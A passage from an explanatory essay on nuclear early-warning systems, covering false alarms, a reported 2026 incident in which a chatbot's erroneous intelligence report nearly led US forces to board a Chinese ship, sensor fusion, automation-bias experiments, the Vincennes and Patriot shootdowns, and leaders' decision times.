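Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. In two 1984 estimates, US intelligence analysts dismissed their statements as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that key leaders genuinely feared an American first strike, and Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, also found that view closer to the truth. Schaefer, however, thinks that many of the Stasi documents read like bureaucratic exercises, and monthly reports continued until April 1989 although relations had greatly improved. The two views are compatible, because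 leaders could be afraid while many of the officers who supplied the reports treated them as a formality.

The advisory board thought that American analysts had made the opposite mistake by explaining away evidence that the fear was real. It wanted important estimates to give each plausible interpretation two weights, one for its probability and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The same two quantities determine the best threshold for a sensor. During Able Archer, US officers saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing. Raising their own alert would have given RYAN's watchers a genuine one to report. The board thought the officers had acted correctly, but by instinct, since nobody had told them what such signs might mean.

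### Predicting an attack before launch

Contractors now sell software that does similar work. Fortune (2024) reported that the company Rhombus Power had used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is modest evidence of skill. To check the software's calibration, a buyer would need all the forecasts the company made at about 80% certainty, including any that predicted invasions that never came, to see whether roughly four in five proved right.

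Rhombus also says that it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. Those predictions are easier to check because satellites and radars detect the launches. But North Korea would have more reason to hide preparations for an attack than for a test, so correctly predicting test launches would not show that the software could predict an attack.

Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence that the warning was right. If a government reinforces its border after a warning and no invasion follows, the warning may have been false, or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy. Similarly, RYAN's managers could have credited Soviet vigilance for every month without an attack.

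Language models have made this kind of analysis much easier to produce. They generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a huge body of writing. They can produce false statements, known as hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on its classified networks. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), their intended uses include "data synthesis" and support for decisions in combat.

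### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to board it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it.

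An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapon components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

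Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

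The chatbot made the original error while fusing the data, but the standard report format helped the error spread. People know that a machine wrote the answer in a chatbot window, but when they read the same claim in an ordinary intelligence report, they assume that an analyst has established it. CHIP.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a laundering of authority. Test data gained the same false authority in November 1979, when it appeared on NORAD's live screens.

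People made every decision in this chain, so the false claim would have spread even under a rule that required only a human in the loop. A check of the underlying evidence stopped the operation, but public accounts do not explain why officials made that check when they did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", a detail missing from other retellings. If commanders always review the evidence before a boarding, a safeguard worked, although late, but if the check happened only because one official was suspicious, the next such error could get through.

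The evidence for the episode is thin because it rests on four anonymous sources. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that two of them described armed personnel preparing to board. One source called the report "entirely false". The widely repeated claim that the episode "almost started a war" is an anonymous source's opinion, and there is no public evidence of how China would have responded to a boarding. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions.

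Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination". Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

The ship's name, the exact date and the chatbot used are not public. Reporters could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. They also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the error is hard to identify. The chatbot may have invented a fact, misread an ambiguous entry on the manifest, or connected the ship with a message about another ship. These errors would need different remedies, and investigators would need the original question and data to tell which one occurred. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified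 a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation.

One of the sources said AI hallucinations had also occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Heavy use could make even a very rare error fairly common. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Many of those prompts were probably for routine paperwork. But if there were 20 million prompts and one in a million led to a false report of a threat, there would be 20 such reports in five months.

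US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that intelligence veterans also said the technology puts analysts under more pressure to produce reports quickly. Writing reports faster improves their accuracy only if someone uses some of the time saved to check the evidence.

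### One score from several sensors

Software that merges radar and infrared data can hide which source a conclusion depends on. In missile warning, this could undermine dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning with two different types of sensor. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Jamestown Foundation, China Brief), Richter and Tom argue that China probably lacks this safeguard.

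China has large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require both to confirm an attack. It is also developing the ability to launch on warning. Richter and Tom found that Chinese military researchers want to detect missiles faster by combining measurements from several sensors in one system. Researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, designed such a system, and papers from 2017 and 2018 used AI-assisted models to merge the measurements into a single result.

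How much this matters depends on when the sensors' data are combined. In late fusion, separate software assesses each sensor's data, and a person or a simple rule then compares the results. In early fusion, one model combines the measurements from all the sensors into one score.

Early fusion can raise a false alarm when a model misjudges the data from one sensor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model multiplies the likelihood ratios from infrared and radar, and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1 million. A real missile might produce a ratio of 10,000 on each sensor, for a product of 100 million. Now suppose that an unfamiliar kind of sun glare leads the model to give the infrared data a ratio of 1 billion. The radar detects nothing, which lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of 100, but the product is still 10 million, so the system raises an alarm. A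 rule that required a ratio of at least 100 from each sensor would have prevented this false alarm.

An officer who saw only the final score could not tell that the sensors disagreed. The problem could be worse in an actual neural network, which may learn to ignore the radar if the infrared data were enough to sort its training examples. Its alarms would then depend on only one of the two sensors.

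Sensor fusion can still reduce both false alarms and misses. Suppose that glare triggers an infrared alarm and, within the same ten minutes, falling debris triggers a radar alarm. Each looks plausible alone, and a rule that only counts alarms would treat them as confirming each other. A system that compares the measurements could find that the radar object's path does not lead back to the place and time of the supposed launch, and reject both. NORAD's staff already check whether reports describe the same event, and software could do this faster. Fusion can also reduce misses because two signals too faint to trigger separate alarms may be convincing together.

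Richter and Tom acknowledge that sensor fusion can limit the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep a system working if a sensor fails. This is a clear advantage for air defence, but it can be dangerous in a decision about nuclear retaliation, because a system that works well with only one sensor can also give a confident false alarm from that sensor alone.

A country could keep the safeguard and most of the benefits of fusion by using the fused score to track objects and alert crews, but requiring separate infrared and radar assessments before anyone considered retaliation. Richter and Tom would regard three things as signs that China had kept dual phenomenology: separate algorithms for each type of sensor, evidence that fused results are only advisory, and more discussion among Chinese leaders of false alarms. They found few of these signs in Chinese publications.

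Richter and Tom have stronger evidence about research than about practice. Journal papers show what engineers are studying, but the rules for using nuclear weapons are secret, so the lack of public discussion proves little. They accept that nobody can assess China's requirements with high confidence. They cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose writers worried mainly about misses, but they also found several Chinese studies of how to suppress false alarms. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

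The United States faces a similar design choice. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for alert software does not specify whether an officer would see each source's assessment or only the combined score.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Provenance is the record of where each claim came from and what people or software did to it. In the ship case, a good record would have linked the words "nuclear weapons" to particular lines in the manifest and the intercepts, and marked the connection between them as a chatbot's inference. A reader with access to those lines could have checked the claim before any aircraft took off. In RYAN, a good record would have shown that an officer sent an alarming report because Moscow had asked for such reports.

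Some military tools already provide part of such a record. The US Army has built a prototype called VictorBot, which answers soldiers' questions from posts on an internal forum. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* reports that VictorBot cites the discussions behind each answer so that soldiers can trace them. GenAI.mil uses a related method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents for the model to base its answer on. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some service members worry that the stored Google search results GenAI.mil uses by default could introduce bad information.

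A citation helps only if someone opens the source and checks that it supports the claim. This is difficult with signals intelligence, because many readers of a report may not have permission to see the original. An agency could instead have a second analyst with access check each important claim against its source before the report goes out. The citations also have to stay with the text at every later step. If the links disappear when an analyst pastes an answer into another tool for formatting, the next reader can't trace the claims to their sources.

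The record should also include the date of each source, because information can be cited accurately and still be too old to use. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran.

Recording the model and sources behind each assessment can also expose false agreement. A commentary summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that several agencies may reach the same conclusion because they use the same underlying model and overlapping data. This is a prediction, not a documented case, but it follows the pattern of other common-cause failures. With such a record, a reader could count three of these reports as one. The commentary also imagines software reducing advisers' conflicting views on whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan to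 a probability of 63.7%, a figure that would look precise but hide their disagreement.

An enemy can still plant false evidence at the start of the chain. A complete record could lead an analyst back to a forged manifest without showing that it was forged. Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that simple AI tools were helping hostile groups undermine leaders' confidence in digital information. Officials who have seen enough forgeries may start to dismiss genuine warnings.

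## When operators follow or reject a machine's alarm

People who have come to depend on a machine may accept its false alarms. This is an example of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A crew that relays a false alarm without checking the sensor data makes an error of commission, because it acts on wrong advice. A crew makes an error of omission if it misses a real launch after it stopped watching the data because no alarm had sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's output when they should follow it.

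These terms describe what people do rather than how they feel. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so trust alone does not predict their behaviour. If a machine is right 95% of the time and a crew has no better evidence, following it is sensible, even though the crew will be wrong 5% of the time. Mistakes like these do not show bias. To detect automation bias, researchers give people other evidence that contradicts the machine.

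### How often people accept a machine's mistakes

Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

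On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right, but on average they followed the wrong advice 3.92 times out of six. Excessive trust does not explain this well, because they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks tended to make more errors of both kinds.

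Overall, students with the aid still did better than those without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84. An average like this is less reassuring in missile warning, where one wrong response could matter more than thousands of correct ones.

Making a machine more reliable can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews evidence that operators are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

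### What false alarms and misses do to an operator

Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. In principle, each should depend on a different kind of error. Frequent false alarms give an operator reason to doubt the next alarm, but not to doubt silence. If the system instead misses many real events, the operator should distrust silence but still act on every alarm.

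Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who steered with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told them which kind of error to expect. The last two columns below follow from the published rates at which students agreed with the aid.

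| Aid | Failures it announced | False alarms in 40 quiet trials | Response time to a true alarm | Failures students reported | Quiet trials students reported as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds | 96% | 7% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds | 93% | 30% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 seconds | 96% | 18% |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm. They were slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials. Before any alarm had sounded, they also steered worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests they were checking the gauge even when the aid was silent. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

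The aid that missed 80% of failures did little harm, because the students knew about its weakness and watched the gauge themselves. They caught 95% of the failures it missed. Skitka's students, whose aid missed only 6 events in 100, caught a much smaller share of the missed events. The tasks differed, but the comparison fits the evidence that rare misses are more dangerous than common ones because complacent operators aren't looking for them.

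One possible reason false alarms do more damage than misses is that people notice them at once, while a miss can go unnoticed. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue, and learned after each trial whether they had been right. When a quarter of the red "threat" cues were false, the students gave no weight to the green "no threat" cues, although 90% of those were correct. When only 5% of the red cues were false, they relied on the green ones. Changing the share of wrong green cues had no measurable effect on compliance with the red ones.

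In all four versions of the experiment, the students would have done better by ignoring the image and following the cue. They gave the machine too little weight, while Skitka's students gave it too much. The difference may be due to the other evidence available, since Skitka's instruments were perfect and the blurred images were less informative than the cues. In both experiments, people relied too little on the better source.

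Results are less consistent outside the laboratory tasks. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and some earlier driving studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) questions whether people will always judge false alarms more harshly than misses, because a person the system fails to detect on a railway line may die, while a false alarm may only delay the train.

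Designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid misses, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. Operators who get many false alarms may then respond late or not at all. If designers calculate the best threshold by assuming that operators respond to every alarm, they will therefore set it too low. Suppose a lower threshold raises a detector's hit rate from 95% to 99%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of alarms that crews act on in time from 98% to 90%. The crews would then act in time on 89% of real attacks instead of 93%.

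These experiments provide little evidence about very rare events. Even when the aid was prone to false alarms, 56% of its alarms were true. Satellite crews discard about 1,200 false tracks for every real one, but sorting tracks is their normal work, and they may not experience each false track as a false alarm. The danger that repeated false alarms will lead people to dismiss a real one is probably greater further up the chain of command, where officers must interrupt other work to respond.

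### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Earlier experiments on automation bias mostly used small American samples and rarely covered military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

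After five practice rounds with feedback, participants tried to identify ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. This produced eight kinds of advice, and a ninth condition had none.

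The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest combined scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

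The curve alone does not prove this, because someone who switches answers 25% of the time could be correctly following good advice. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the relevant switches were from a wrong answer to a right one, and the rest were from right to wrong. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were improvements. However, the expert end of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

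Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected whether they followed the AI's advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is reasonable if practice scores reflect skill, but it also means a confident operator may reject correct advice.

### The West Point cadets

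In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

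| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%) come from a regression limited to 870 trials with wrong advice. About half of all advice was wrong, so excluding the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Its figures are the better measure of how often a person will accept a machine's mistake.

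The rejection rates are harder to interpret because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. Many of the people counted as rejecting advice had therefore probably given the correct answer already. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. Taken literally, the figures would mean that both groups rejected about 90% of correct advice.

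Accuracy in the practice rounds allows a rough correction. Cadets were right in 77% of those rounds and the public in 52%, barely better than guessing. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the public about four-fifths. The cadets may therefore have been less averse to the algorithm than the public, although the published comparison shows no difference. By the same method, cadets gave up a correct answer for a wrong one about 10% of the time, and the public about 35%. These estimates are approximate because participants had no time limit in practice and nothing was hidden from them.

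Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost equal. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the result shows only that cadets respond to claims about testing. Responding to such claims is useful when they are true, but it could lead cadets to trust a system too much if a contractor exaggerates.

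The study does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. Nobody assigned people to the academy at random or tested the cadets before and after their training. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% were men, while the public group came from nine countries and was 43% male. One survey was done in 2022 and the other in 2025, and public use of chatbots grew enormously in between. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the finding. In the article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

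The stakes were also low, since cadets received a small course bonus for taking part and a wrong identification harmed nobody. The cadets were not experienced warning crews. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. It therefore did not test whether cadets would keep watching a screen on which no alarm appeared.

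### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the attack killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's military also used.

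The Vincennes' Aegis combat system, which combines radar with computers and displays, tracked the airliner accurately. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then began reporting that it was descending, although it was still climbing. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* says the crew also believed that the slow airliner was flying as fast as a fighter.

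The crew also believed a false reading. Friendly and civilian aircraft answer coded radio signals from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. An operator's IFF console showed a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had left the equipment aimed at the airfield area, where it may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre challenged the F-14 label.

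Some later accounts treat the case as algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its conclusion. But according to the official investigation, Aegis could not identify aircraft types and left that judgement to people. The crew misread accurate altitude data and accepted a misleading IFF signal, so the case also includes something close to automation bias.

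Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. But he doubted that the altitude error had decided the outcome. The aircraft was heading towards the ship and did not answer warnings, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the captain had less than five minutes. In those circumstances the captain wanted clear evidence that the aircraft was harmless but never received it.

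Crowe's argument implies that better data might not have saved the airliner, because the crew already thought an attack was likely and treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile. Nobody can test this, but reports of a descent in the last half-minute must at least have made waiting seem more dangerous.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes on radars. Its operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The control station showed the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review,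 and a missile icon does not show how uncertain the classification is.

Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Software that misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile would have produced about four false classifications alongside the nine real missiles. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a target classified as a missile was much more likely to be one and crews had little time to question the computer.

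The board found that IFF, the system meant to protect friendly aircraft, had also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries received little information from other air-defence systems. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within its procedures. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide.

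*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can work manually, recommend targets or fire automatically. The Army made automatic engagement the default and relied on repetitive drills, while the Navy had several sailors assess each contact and warned them that IFF (identification friend or foe) could malfunction. In some Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target.

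The Patriot crews probably had no personal bias. They followed their training and procedures, so the Army as an organisation had placed too much trust in the software. Teaching operators to be sceptical will achieve little if the rules still require quick approval. Relying more on human judgement is not enough either, as the Vincennes case shows. In both cases people had very little time, and a missing or misleading IFF signal made a harmless aircraft look hostile.

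### Which remedies have measured effects

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students to test several remedies for automation bias. Some students were taught that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what errors this causes and how to prevent them. These students still followed wrong advice an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. The training did not reduce errors of omission.

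Neither simply telling students they must verify the advice nor displaying the word "Verify" with every recommendation produced a reliable improvement. Explaining how people go wrong seems to have helped more than ordering them to be careful. This is better evidence for training than the West Point comparison because every group used the same simulator and aid.

Adding a second crew member did not help either, as pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals. However, the partners shared a screen and an aid, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test independent checking. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the false report of a descent, and investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view separately. The officers who caught NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 had sensor data that had not passed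 through the faulty equipment, which was more useful than a second opinion.

The way software presents its advice can reduce some errors. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched medical images with software that marked suspicious areas. They missed 21% of cancers when the software presented its marks in a "confirm" mode, compared with 32% in an "interactive" mode, although the comparison is less secure because the figures come from separate experiments. Wrong marks caused additional false alarms in the confirm mode, as they did when the marks appeared automatically. The confirm mode therefore reduced misses without eliminating errors of commission, whereas Skitka's training did the reverse.

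Showing operators how certain the machine is may not improve their decisions. In the best experiment on this, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's probabilities for each disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses. The probabilities improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

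The radiologists used the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A warning officer would likewise count the same evidence twice if they treated a high score as confirmation of an infrared image that the software had also analysed. A display should therefore show which sensor data a score depends on, as well as how certain the software is.

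Radiologists made better diagnoses when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless people learn to combine the evidence properly, hospitals should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For a warning centre, this suggests letting software remove obvious clutter and having officers judge ambiguous cases before they see the software's score. Nobody has published a test of that arrangement with missile-warning crews, who have less time than radiologists.

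For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It did not measure how much these changes would reduce mistakes. More control would give crews a better chance to recognise a friendly aircraft, but only if they also had better information about it. More control would also slow their response to a real missile, and one operator can't use the extra authority well if the decision still has to be made within 60 seconds.

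## How leaders judge a warning when minutes remain

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A president warned of an intercontinental missile would have longer, but detection, checks and telephone calls would take up much of the missile's flight time. The time left to decide depends on how far the missile has to travel, how fast the warning chain works and, above all, whether the country means to launch before the warheads land.

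### The time budget

Brown and Lewis write in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Once the president has given the order, they write, American land-based missiles need two minutes to launch and submarine missiles need 12. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for everything before the order. In Global Zero's timeline, warning teams take about four minutes to assess the attack, and staff take up to five more to reach the president.

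The table shows what remains of two flight times after subtracting these figures. The second column is hypothetical and applies American speeds to a flight of 700 kilometres, roughly the distance between Islamabad and New Delhi.

| Step | Russia to the United States | A 700-kilometre flight |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Up to 30 minutes | About 7 minutes |
| Detection and assessment | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
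| Contact with the leader | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| Launch of land-based missiles | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Left for briefing and decision | About 19 minutes | None (4 minutes short) |

Global Zero's own 2012 estimate, which Brown and Lewis quote, is that the president would have "at most twelve minutes" to decide. This is lower than the figure in the table and more realistic, because the table's subtraction leaves no time for officers to explain the options, for the president to prove his or her identity, or for missiles to get clear of their silos before the first warhead arrives.

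None of these numbers is an official figure for how long a president would have. The flight time follows from physics, Brown and Lewis give the launch times without citing a government document, and the rest are Global Zero's estimates. In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the US government promised to "maximize the time available to the President", but the measures Brown and Lewis quote from it don't specify a number of minutes.

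The 12 minutes for submarine missiles need not come out of the president's time, because a submarine at sea can fire after the enemy's warheads land. The order only has to go out while someone with authority to give it is alive and the transmitters still work. But a missile fired by an enemy submarine 2,000 kilometres away would arrive in about 12 minutes, and the same subtraction would leave the president about one minute.

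For short distances, the flight time is easy to estimate. A missile on the path that needs the least speed to cover a range R coasts for about:

time = √(2R / g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At a range of 700 kilometres, the missile would coast for 378 seconds, a little over six minutes, and the powered part of the flight adds about a minute. A flatter path or a launch site nearer the border would shorten the flight. At 300 kilometres, the missile would coast for about four minutes.

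If India or Pakistan completed every step in half the American time, the leader would still have only about a minute and a half to decide. NORAD took six to eight minutes to reject the false alarm of November 1979. That was quick enough for an intercontinental attack, but missiles with a seven-minute flight would have been landing around the time the officers finished. A leader cannot realistically decide on sensor data alone in such a short time. The leader could wait for the strike to land, give officers the authority to respond, or act on intelligence that an attack is coming before any missile is launched. The last option relies on strategic warning, which is much weaker evidence than a missile track.

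### Launching on warning or waiting for explosions

Leaders face a deadline of minutes only if they want to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. The pressure to do so comes mostly from having land-based missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can target in advance. Weiner (2020) notes in *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* that critics of US strategy have long considered these missiles especially dangerous because their vulnerability will lead to launch on warning.

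The US government keeps the option of launching under attack without saying that it would use it. In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of "Launch Under Attack" in its plans while keeping the ability to launch that way. STRATCOM objects to the phrase "hair-trigger alert" because it ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps that a launch requires. When Brown and Lewis wrote, just under 1,000 American warheads were on day-to-day alert.

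The Soviet Union studied the same choice in the late 1960s and decided differently. A government commission settled a dispute over strategy between rival missile designers, which was so bitter that people called it the "small civil war". According to Podvig, the commission rejected launch on warning and recommended a "deep second strike", which meant absorbing the attack and then retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far enough forward to detect an attack early, so launch on warning would have given its leaders almost no time.

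The procedure that followed from this decision had two separate commands. In peacetime, the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system raised an alarm, it also indicated the scale, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". The duty officer at the General Staff then set up a conference call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they used their portable terminals to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels that could carry a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The leaders could order a launch only after the General Staff received confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and they could still decide against it. One veteran of the programme told Podvig that the leaders might not have retaliated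 for a single explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

In the early 1980s the Soviet military began preparing for what it called "launch from under attack". The name is easily confused with the American "launch under attack", but the two kinds of launch require different evidence.

| Posture | What leaders need before they order a launch | When the missiles leave |
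|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning, in Barrett and colleagues' narrow sense | Reports from one type of sensor | Before any warhead lands |
| US "launch under attack", in the same authors' sense | Reports from both satellites and radars | Before any warhead lands |
| Soviet "launch from under attack" | Confirmed nuclear explosions | While more warheads are arriving |
| Soviet "deep second strike" | Confirmed nuclear explosions | After the attack |

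The broader definition of launch on warning includes the American posture but neither of the Soviet ones. For the Soviet version to work, engineers had to harden the silos so that a missile could launch after a warhead had hit the silo next to it.

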